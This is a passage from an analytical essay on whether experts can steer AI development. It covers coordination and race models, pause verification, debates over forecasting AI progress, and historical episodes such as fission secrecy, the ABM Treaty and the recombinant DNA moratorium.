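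Suppose that *n* developers each have an independent probability *p* of releasing a system that should not be released. The probability that at least one releases it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 10%, that is 34% for four developers and 88% for twenty. If all twenty halve *p* to 5%, the figure falls only to 64%. To bring it down to 34%, each would have to reduce *p* to about 2%. An expert who campaigns for general caution will therefore find it hard to offset a growing number of developers.

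The result changes if decisions are correlated, as they might be if developers rely on the same expert assessment. Suppose that with probability *r* all developers make one common decision, and otherwise they decide independently. The probability of at least one release becomes

*rp* + (1 − *r*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*)

where *r* is also the correlation between any two developers' decisions.

| Developers | Independent, *p* = 0.1 | Independent, *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.1, correlation 0.5 | *p* = 0.1, correlation 0.9 | *p* = 0.1, one common decision |
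|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 19% | 22% | 12% | 10% |
| 9 | 61% | 37% | 36% | 15% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 49% | 18% | 10% |

For twenty developers, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the overall probability more than halving each developer's probability does. Partial agreement also helps. If the twenty form four blocs that each follow one assessment, the overall probability is 34%, the same as for four independent developers. A small group of experts can therefore matter even if they can't make anyone more cautious on average, provided that developers trust the same experts.

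Relying on a shared assessment has two problems. Developers who reject it are probably more willing than most to release the system. If nineteen of the twenty follow it and the last has a 50% chance of going ahead, the probability of at least one release is 55%. The shared assessment may also be wrong, in which case all twenty release the system, which independent developers would almost never do. This is no worse than a single release if the first one causes all the harm and nobody can undo it, but it is much worse if the harm grows with each release.

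When several people could each act alone, the group is biased towards action, which Bostrom and colleagues call the "unilateralist's curse". They propose a "principle of conformity", under which each person should become reluctant enough to act alone that the bias disappears. People could share their evidence, leave the decision to an institution, or require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In an example with four people, the right threshold for that estimate is one standard deviation above zero. Even letting the tallest person decide for everybody would remove the bias, though that person could still make mistakes.

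If the action is actually good, a group that follows the principle may delay it needlessly. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that history doesn't clearly support their principle. The mathematics is still sound, but it applies to releases that would do more harm than good, and people can disagree about how many AI releases fit that description.

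### Grace's case for coordination

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group known for its surveys of AI researchers, disputed the assumption that developers are in an arms race. Grace compared three games between two players, each of whom can build AI or wait. A player who builds loses one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. In a second game, building by either player destroys everything, and both lose ten units. In a third, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and if the players survive, they are back in the arms race. The table shows the payoffs to one player, Ana.

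| What happens | Arms race | Building is always fatal | Building is fatal half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ana builds alone | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Ana's rival builds alone | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, Ana should build no matter what her rival does. If building is always fatal, she should never build. If it is fatal half the time, she should do the same as her rival, so it is as stable for both to wait as for both to build.

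Grace stressed that her numbers were made up, but the game shows what Ana's choice depends on. If *q* is the probability of destruction, building alone is worth 9 − 20*q*, so if her rival waits, Ana will wait too only if *q* is above 45%. That is far above 5–10%, which Grace gives as the typical machine learning researcher's estimate. But the threshold depends on how bad Ana thinks destruction would be. If she would lose 100 units instead of ten, it falls to about 8%, and someone who puts the risk at 10% would wait if the rival did. If the rival is going to build anyway, Ana should build too unless *q* is above 90%, however terrible destruction would be, because her restraint wouldn't prevent it.

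Experts can therefore change what competition leads to by changing what people believe. A company head who becomes convinced that there is a 10% risk of ruin may switch from always building to building only if others do. In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace compared AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by stepping carefully, but one person might sprint for fear that a clumsier neighbour will. She also noted that whether Meta beats Microsoft matters little to most people but a great deal to those companies' researchers and investors. The researchers and investors may face payoffs like those in the arms race even when other people do not.

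Even when a rival is racing, a developer can sometimes do better by working on safety than by going faster. In one of Grace's more detailed models, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and half of each side's safety work also makes the other side's AI safer. If the rival puts everything into speed, the developer's best response is still to put everything into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning unsafely. This result depends on the assumed numbers, and especially on whether the rival would use the safety work.

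Her essay also points to valuable technologies that people have held back, such as human cloning and geoengineering. This didn't require a world government, because in many cases countries with quite different cultures came to similar views. Economic pressure can also be weaker than people imagine. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a medicine until 1939.

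However, giving up cloning doesn't make a country easier to defeat. The history of arms control is a better guide to military technologies, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Grace's examples are therefore more persuasive for AI products that people find disturbing or dangerous than for systems that generals think they need.

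In *An easy coordination problem?* (April 2026), Grace asked what exactly would stop Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic from arranging a mutual pause if they wanted one. All four have said that AI poses a huge risk. She noted that they are rich, clever and well connected, and that one of them has won a world team championship in Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. They would also need China's leader to agree, but she saw no reason to assume that he would refuse to talk or that they had nothing to offer him.

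### Defection, verification and later entrants

One obstacle to a pause is that the four may not all want one. They may agree that the risk is huge but disagree about whether it is 5% or 50%, and in Grace's game that can determine whether a player always builds or waits for others. A leader may also be unable to speak for the company's investors. Competition law is another obstacle, because authorities tend to treat an agreement between rivals to hold back products as a cartel.

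Even leaders who want a pause need confidence that the others will pause too. In the version of Grace's game where building is fatal half the time, waiting is better than building only if Ana is at least 80% sure that her rival will wait. If she has eight rivals who decide independently, and the pause fails if any one of them builds, she has to be about 97% sure of each. Friends or companies that can inspect each other might reach that level of trust, but competitors who only exchange promises probably can't.

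Some promises are easier to verify than others. People can easily copy or steal software and data, as Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out, but a frontier training run needs so many chips that inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding it. Improving an existing model, or skipping safety tests on it, is much easier to hide. A cap on compute would weaken over time, as export controls on chips do.

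Governments may also resist inspections because cyber weapons depend on secrecy and lose their value once an inspector has listed them, whereas an inspector can count the explosives in a store without making them less useful. International inspectors do monitor nuclear technology, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues note that they deal mostly with regional powers, and that great powers have never accepted anything so intrusive. In the race model, inspections could also increase the danger if they reveal how capable each company is and the agreement then collapses, because the companies would start racing with more information than before. In the table's example of nine teams with µ = 6, going from private to public knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 1.9% to 30%. Inspectors should therefore report whether a company is keeping its promise, but reveal as little as possible about how good its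 models are.

Later entrants would limit what an agreement among the four leaders could achieve, even if the four trusted each other completely. Of the nine or so companies near the frontier, five would be outside the agreement: Meta and four Chinese developers. If each of the five independently had a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous capability in a given period, there would be a 41% chance that at least one did, compared with 61% for all nine. A pause among the four would also delay a new capability's general availability by only about four months, because open-weight models currently lag by about that long.

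That figure may be too pessimistic. Followers copy the leaders' methods and may train on their models' outputs, so a pause by the leaders could slow everyone. But followers could still use existing methods and buy more chips, and nobody knows how fast they would advance without anyone to copy. A pause of a few months looks feasible even if the followers don't join. A pause of several years would require governments to restrict access to chips or bind the other companies by law.

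Norms and professional disapproval won't be enough, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, when a developer can gain more by taking a risk than it loses from others' disapproval. They think national standards can work for the use of AI but are weaker against a race to develop it. They discuss four international arrangements:

- Under a non-proliferation regime, states that have the technology stop others from getting it and agree on norms for its use. This deals with later entrants but lets the leaders go on competing.
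- Caps on development, with intrusive monitoring by states or an international body, would restrain the leaders too, if inspectors could detect cheating.
- An international monopoly would put the most advanced AI under one organisation. It needs less intrusive monitoring but requires countries to give up some sovereignty.
- One state could come to dominate without anyone's agreement, which would end the race but leave everyone else dependent on that state's restraint.

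They conclude that it is too early to tell whether non-proliferation, verification or a monopoly is most feasible. Company heads can't create any of these by themselves, but they can persuade governments to try, which may be the most useful thing the four leaders on Grace's list could do.

### When competition leaves room for choice

The sceptics are right about decisions where precautions take a lot of time, the first company to finish gets most of the reward, and outsiders are close behind. In those conditions a cautious company mainly drops out of the race, as one team in nine does in the model. Good intentions don't change this, because the unilateralist's curse applies to well-meaning developers too. Voluntary restraint will probably fail to delay a profitable and widely understood capability for years.

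Grace is right if only a few people have to agree, they believe that building the system would probably harm them too, and they can check on each other. Frontier AI development partly meets these conditions. There are few companies, and large training runs are hard to hide. But the companies' leaders disagree about the size of the risk, and some of them profit from building AI while other people would bear most of the potential losses. An agreement between the United States and China on the largest training runs would meet the conditions better than a pact between company heads, because each government could bind all the companies in its country and only two parties would have to trust each other.

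Competition also does much less to discourage precautions that take little time. Armstrong and colleagues thought little could be done to change how much a team gains by taking risks, since this depends mostly on the technology, but they suggested directing research towards approaches where the gain is small. Making precautions faster also reduces the gain. If researchers find a way to do the same safety work in half the time, a company gains only half as much by skipping it, which in the model is equivalent to doubling µ. For nine teams that know nobody's capability, with *e* = 0.5, doubling µ from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of disaster from 78% to 56% without any team having to trust another.

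## Whether experts can foresee enough to steer

Someone has to judge in advance whether a precaution will do more good than harm. Tyler Cowen doubts that anyone can do this for AI.

### Radical agnosticism and the reply to it

In his 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen based his radical agnosticism on history. Nobody foresaw what fire, printing or fossil fuels would do, and he considers AI a change of the same kind, so he thinks every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely. His advice to go ahead with AI also assumes that the stable world most living Americans grew up in is ending anyway. Since nobody can choose to keep that world, he argues, society should at least gain something from AI.

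Cowen doesn't expect AI development to go smoothly. He linked the printing press to the wars of religion and the spread of Hitler's and Lenin's writings, but said he would still take it "in a heartbeat".

The blogger Scott Alexander answered him in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. People would have no idea what it would do, and they wouldn't find that reassuring.

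Alexander then considered whether Cowen had a better argument in mind, that inventions hardly ever kill everyone, so AI probably won't either. But the estimated risk depends on the comparison. Alexander counted about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. He also counted about a dozen cases of a more intelligent species replacing its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.

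Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures, but the number of futures depends on how finely someone divides them. Suppose there are 100 detailed scenarios, each with a probability of 1%, and everyone dies in 30 of them. Each scenario is unlikely, as Cowen says, but the chance of extinction is 30%.

Alexander's own rule has a similar weakness. He thinks a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Applied to the statement that AI will kill everyone, the rule gives 50%, but dividing the odds equally among AI killing everyone, making everyone rich and changing little gives 33%. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, and Alexander's personal estimate of 33% rests on his other arguments about AI.

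The history in Cowen's argument is mostly right, though people did foresee some effects. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet. He expected the warming to be slow and thought people would welcome it, so he predicted the effect much better than its importance. Cowen is also right that slowing AI down would have unpredictable effects. Agnosticism therefore supports neither delay nor pressing ahead. Cowen came close to saying this in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), a talk at Google DeepMind. He told his audience, "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried," while discussing the upheaval AI may bring to professions and politics.

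### Collingridge and Hayek on what planners cannot know

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, laws and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the early 1900s, for example, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. When congestion and exhaust fumes became serious, people had already built towns around the car.

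Collingridge still saw some hope of control. He advised people who must decide in ignorance to prefer options whose mistakes they can notice early and correct easily. Keeping a model's weights private is such an option, but open-weight rivals are only about four months behind, so a developer has little time to correct mistakes about a new capability. Testing before release reveals some of a model's effects earlier. But testers mostly find the harms they look for and can miss others, as the royal commission on motor cars did when it focused on dust.

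Experts sometimes foresee a harm early but can't prevent it. Public health researchers warned about leaded petrol in 1925, soon after companies began to sell it, but they lacked power over those companies, and the United States started phasing it out only in the 1970s.

Friedrich Hayek's essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) argues that an economy relies heavily on knowledge of particular circumstances that no central authority can collect, such as which ships are sailing half empty. By the time officials have turned such facts into statistics, the details are lost or out of date. Prices let people benefit from one another's knowledge without collecting it. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them need to know why.

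Hayek's argument is strong against experts who want to decide how everyone should use AI. No committee knows as much about a ward's routines as its nurses do, or as much about a farm as its farmer does. AI may not change this soon. Cowen thinks AI systems still lack so much information that gathering it could become one of the largest parts of the economy.

Hayek's argument is much weaker against experts who want to influence the properties of AI systems. He accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, although someone would still have to choose them. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is largely a scientific question that local experience won't settle. Prices also don't reflect harm to outsiders. Someone who buys a cheap model with weak safeguards doesn't pay for the damage when another customer uses it to attack a hospital.

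### The forecasting record

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts' foresight over about two decades and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked 284 people who analysed politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, typically whether something such as a country's growth rate would rise, fall or stay about the same. Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts. On average, the experts did little or no better than someone who gave every option equal odds, and they did worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

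In later tournaments, Tetlock found people who forecast world events unusually well, and called them superforecasters. He is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares predictions that 169 superforecasters and specialists made in 2022. The two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025.

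Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader of the institute's report pointed out that this was five of the 15 problems, and that earlier models had between them already solved three of the 15. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the result exaggerates how suddenly AI improved.

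Other forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that asked about models' 80% time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes 80% of the time. Models had almost reached the median expert's forecast for the end of the year before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI researchers and Todd himself had also underestimated progress. The main exception was company leaders, who were too optimistic, although what they predicted for the next six months generally happened within six to 18 months.

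The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, also expected AI to progress faster than it did. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* by estimating how fast each predicted quantity had changed compared with the prediction. A score of 1 means on schedule, and 0.5 means half as fast.

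| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score | Median expert: 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), best score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
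| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), best score | *AI 2027*: 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | *AI 2027*: $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects yet |

Across all the quantities, progress was about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this estimate to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. At 65%, the 33 months from the scenario's publication to the end of 2027 would become 51, which moves its final events to mid-2029. At 75%, they would happen around the end of 2028. Both dates assume that the pace stays constant, which few people expect.

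The grade has some weaknesses. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they averaged them. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by type, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons kept pace with the group's model but advanced at only 66% of the pace in a graph the group had published, which contained an error. Even so, few forecasters publish so many testable claims, and a scenario that many readers thought extreme came closer to the truth than most of the median forecasts in the table.

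Experts can reason well about AI progress and still misjudge when AGI will arrive. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated its arrival date by comparing the growth of computing power with the amount that AGI might need. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander credits her with foreseeing the AI boom and being right on most points that critics disputed. But her central estimate fell in the 2050s, which he now considers about twenty years too late.

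Nearly all of this evidence concerns what AI can do and how much revenue it generates, usually within two years. Cowen's claim was about what a technology eventually does to society, which hardly any of these forecasts test. The correct predictions about GDP and employment are weak evidence against him, because it is easy to predict correctly that little will change in a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* leaves open whether people who forecast accurately over short periods also do so over longer ones.

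### How far experts disagree

Experts also disagree with each other a great deal. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. If variation here means variance, learning which expert to trust would remove half of it. The standard deviation would fall by only about 29%, so a government that picked the right adviser would still face most of the uncertainty.

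In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming AGI arrives, the median expert's central estimate was 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25% chance that it comes after 2065.

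The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress, and its dates keep moving. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. They had changed their minds largely because of an estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. They were right to respond to evidence, but a policy that depended on the exact date would have needed rewriting twice in one year.

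More technical knowledge might not settle such disputes. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the disputes depend partly on assumptions about history, such as whether technological progress accelerates indefinitely or levels off. Both assumptions have produced bad forecasts. In the early 1900s, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal production and concluded that progress would become practically infinite by 2025. A century later, the forecaster Theodore Modis assumed that growth levels off and predicted that internet use in the United States would stop growing at about 72%, but it has since passed 90%. Fisher and Severini want philosophers and historians to join the debate. This might expose weak assumptions, though nothing in Tetlock's results suggests that these scholars would forecast better.

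Forecasts can affect what they predict. If enough companies and governments believe AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it first, and that race may be what produces it. An expert who publishes an early date as a warning may therefore make AGI arrive sooner.

### Forecasting outcomes and choosing measures

Experts can sometimes choose good measures without knowing what will happen, just as a driver can wear a seat belt without predicting a crash. Repairing software flaws before a powerful hacking model spreads is useful whether such models arrive in one year or ten, and the same is true of most work on resilience. These measures take money and effort, but someone who can't say whether a disaster has a 5% or a 50% chance may still be sure that a precaution requiring little of either is worthwhile.

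Other measures help in some futures and do harm in others. Suppose strict chip controls slow China's AI developers now but also push China to build its own chip industry sooner. The United States gains *g* if transformative AI arrives before that industry matures and loses *l* if it arrives afterwards. If *p* is the probability of early arrival, the controls are worthwhile when

*p* > *l*/(*g* + *l*)

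If the gain from the controls would be twice the loss, *p* has to be above one third to justify them. If the Chinese industry would mature in 2039, the median figures from the institute's panel imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by then (25% of 80%), which would count against the controls. The AI Futures Project's dates would support them. Steering with a measure like this requires a forecast, and experts don't agree on one.

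In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi gives a sensible test for plans under these conditions. He thinks superintelligence could plausibly arrive in 2027 but probably won't. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails should the crucial events come later.

Even if a measure seems useful in every future, someone has to predict what it will do. This is a conditional forecast, and there is little evidence of how well experts make such forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that a conditional forecast isn't necessarily a causal one. For example, governments may pass strict safety laws mainly after serious accidents. A forecaster could then correctly predict more accidents in countries with strict laws, even though the laws prevent some. Causal forecasts are also hard to score, because nobody observes what would have happened under the other policy.

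Experts need less foresight if they choose measures with quick, visible results. A developer can try a safeguard on some users, count how many attacks get through, and adjust the safeguard the next week. That takes little more than the short-term prediction that Cowen thinks people can manage. Deliberately slowing AI by several years takes far more, because its value depends on who catches up, what people do with the extra time and how politics changes in the meantime. Cowen's agnosticism is a serious objection to confident plans of that kind, but not to most work on the properties of AI systems.

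### When AI makes expertise cheap

Experts may also lose influence because AI makes their knowledge less scarce. In his DeepMind talk, Cowen said that AI systems already know things better than professors do, so a young person will gain less by becoming an intellectual. He expects far fewer intellectuals but thinks each will matter more, as Hegel and Kierkegaard did when there were few philosophers. He mentioned a Washington think tank advertising for one person to do the work of a whole think tank with AI agents.

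Forecasting is a good test of this because it is a part of expertise that people can score. Alexander reported that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) found that professional forecasters on Metaculus still beat individual bots as of May. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) looked at a test that gives forecasters a prediction market's current price along with the question. None of the 527 human and AI forecasters clearly beat that price, so a system could score well by copying it. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Human experts therefore seem likely to keep an advantage longest on conditional questions, which steering depends on, although it is unclear how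 good they are at them.

If ten advisers with AI agents replaced a hundred without them, the smaller group could be just as influential, but its members might not be the best judges. Cowen expects charisma and personal appearances to count for more, and says he has made about two and a half times as many appearances since GPT-4 came out. Fame is a poor guide to how well experts can foresee events. Tetlock found that the experts who appeared most in the media tended to be more overconfident than the others.

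Influence would probably also move towards companies. Cowen expects corporations and wealthy patrons to support many of the remaining intellectuals, who may find it harder to criticise the people paying them. A minister who asks a chatbot instead of a professor still depends on experts, but they are the ones who trained the model. Those experts can also study systems before release, while an independent adviser has to wait.

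## Scientists' influence on nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and ozone policy

Experts who are right about a technology still have to persuade people with power to act. Scientists have tried to do this many times since the 1930s. One attempt led to an ozone treaty that every country joined, while another failed because one laboratory refused to take part.

### What an epistemic community is

Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, called the groups that manage this epistemic communities. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share four things:

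- values, which give them a reason to act
- beliefs about cause and effect, which connect possible policies to their results
- standards for judging whether a claim is valid
- a policy project, meaning a set of problems they work on because they think people will be better off for it.

Members of an interest group or a social movement also want the same outcome, but they needn't share beliefs about cause and effect. Haas suggests that if new evidence undermined an epistemic community's causal beliefs, its members would withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. Members of a profession share knowledge but not a goal. Economists as a whole are a profession, while Keynesian economists could be an epistemic community.

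By this definition, the expert class in AI is not one epistemic community, because people like Tyler Cowen and the writers on LessWrong disagree about causes and aims. Part of it might be one. *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) quotes researchers who use the term "epistemic community" for people working on AI safety.

In Haas's account, such a community gains influence when officials face a problem they don't understand, often after a crisis, and can't tell which policy would serve their country or even their own careers. They ask experts, who explain what causes what. These explanations rule out some options and may change what the government thinks it wants. Some of the experts then take posts in agencies and advisory bodies, where their influence can outlast the crisis. If colleagues abroad do the same, several governments can arrive at similar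 policies.

Haas thought that experts influence the form of a policy, but that the distribution of power largely determines how far states follow their advice. He also noted that leaders sometimes consult experts to justify a decision they have already made, or to have someone to blame. To judge whether scientists influenced a government, we therefore have to ask what it would have done without them, as well as whether it listened to them and did what they recommended.

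### Keeping nuclear fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear explosives since 1933. He realised that if a neutron could split an atom's nucleus and release more than one neutron, those neutrons could split other nuclei in a chain reaction. In January 1939, he learned that scientists in Europe had split uranium. He wanted physicists to stop publishing on the subject so that Nazi Germany would not find out whether a bomb was possible.

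In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed what happened next from letters, telegrams and interviews. The crucial unknown was how many neutrons each fission released. Only two groups were running experiments that could measure this, one at Columbia University around Szilard and Enrico Fermi, and one in Paris under Frédéric Joliot. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!", but he gave way when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him.

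By early April, leading physicists in Britain and a group in Washington had agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr had also agreed, though he doubted the plan would work. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them.

Joliot refused because he believed in open science and needed results to raise money for nuclear power, which seemed much closer than a bomb. He also doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. The request had come from two refugees with no official standing, and Fermi had recently written to him about fission without mentioning secrecy. An inaccurate American press release had also led him to think the main finding was already public. Weart thinks Joliot might have taken the plan more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had proposed it.

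On 22 April, Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, which began to support research, and the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union. It is less clear how much time secrecy would have gained, since German chemists had discovered fission and German physicists could have measured the neutrons themselves.

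A year later, largely the same people succeeded. According to AI Impacts, physicists throughout the United States knew Szilard by May 1940 as the main advocate of secrecy. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had discussed it with him at length, had just joined a division of the National Research Council. He used this position to write to journal editors and propose that a committee check all papers on fission before publication. Authors would get credit later, with the original date. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled everything American journals printed on fission, without government involvement.

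Withholding one measurement may have mattered a good deal. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor, and his university persuaded him not to publish the figure. Later in 1940, German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart says only that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

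The war was one change since 1939, as German troops were overrunning France when the editors agreed. The plan was also better. Breit had an official position and needed to persuade only a few editors, who handled nearly all the important American papers, rather than every laboratory. The 1940 plan also covered only American journals, so a refusal in Paris could no longer stop it.

### Starting a weapons programme

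In August 1939, after the secrecy plan had failed, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that he and Szilard had prepared. It warned that Germany might build a nuclear bomb and asked for contact between the government and the physicists. Roosevelt set up a committee, the kind of response Haas's theory predicts. But Weart describes the committee as nearly inactive, and its first grant was just $6,000. The American programme accelerated only in 1941, after British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible. The letter probably brought the programme forward a little, but it did not create it alone.

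Szilard helped start the bomb project, but it is harder to say whether he steered the technology as he intended. He wanted the United States to have a bomb before Germany did. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without one, and in July he and about 70 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first announcing terms and giving Japan a chance to surrender. The petition had no effect. *The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a review of this episode, points out that Szilard was prominent among the project's scientists but never gained any real standing in the government.

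### The strategists behind arms control

In the late 1950s, American physicists, economists and strategists developed a theory of nuclear arms control. They wanted strategic stability, in which neither superpower would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. They argued that each side should therefore protect its missiles in hardened silos and on submarines so that it could always retaliate.

Surprisingly, on this theory both countries are safer if neither defends its cities against missiles. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 900 of the victim's. A defence that can stop 100 missiles is nearly useless against a first strike of 1,000, but it would stop all 100 missiles the victim had left. Such a defence makes attacking first more tempting, and the other side will want more missiles to overcome it.

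Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argued that an American epistemic community created this idea and passed it on to the Soviet Union, and that the idea led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The community was quite small. President Eisenhower's first Science Advisory Committee, which brought several of the community's members into the White House, had 18 people. According to *Adler Emergence of Cooperation* (2008), a set of reading notes that quotes the article at length, some members thought clashing national interests caused war and others blamed the weapons themselves. But both camps supported the same short-term measures.

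Their ideas soon entered government. On 26 September 1961, Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, as the former diplomat James Goodby recounts. In 1970, The Harvard Crimson reported that a Harvard research centre had prodded two officials to promote a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and that the officials persuaded an American negotiator to propose it. The strategists also met regularly with Soviet scientists, and one such group had been meeting since 1965.

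In 1967, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the argument against missile defence because he saw nothing wrong with protecting one's own people. Five years later, his government signed a treaty that limited each side to two defensive sites. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign, which Adler lists in a note. They thought the Americans were ahead in technology, wanted formal recognition as equals, and hoped for better relations with the West and savings for the civilian economy. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty succeeded because it served disarmament, stability and national advantage at once, so people who disagreed about the purpose of arms control could all support it.

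These interests explain why the two governments wanted a deal, but they don't fully explain why it restricted defences, which most people would consider the least threatening weapons. The strategists probably had the most influence on this choice. They had much less influence on the size of the arsenals. The 1972 agreements limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the two countries' combined strategic warheads more than doubled by the mid-1980s.

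The historian Benjamin Wilson offers a more critical account in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). He found that American strategists argued for protected missiles before they had a theory of stability, and later applied the theory inconsistently to support policies they wanted for other reasons. Many of them represented military research organisations and weapons contractors. They always favoured more weapons research and worked hard to argue that disarmament was unrealistic.

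If Wilson is right, these experts fail Haas's test, because people who adjust a theory to suit their employers behave like an interest group. Their ideas may still have shaped the treaty, but the experts were part of the weapons establishment and advised it to do much of what it already wanted, rather than restraining it from outside.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that they might accidentally create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers worldwide to postpone the most worrying experiments. As far as anyone knows, all researchers complied.

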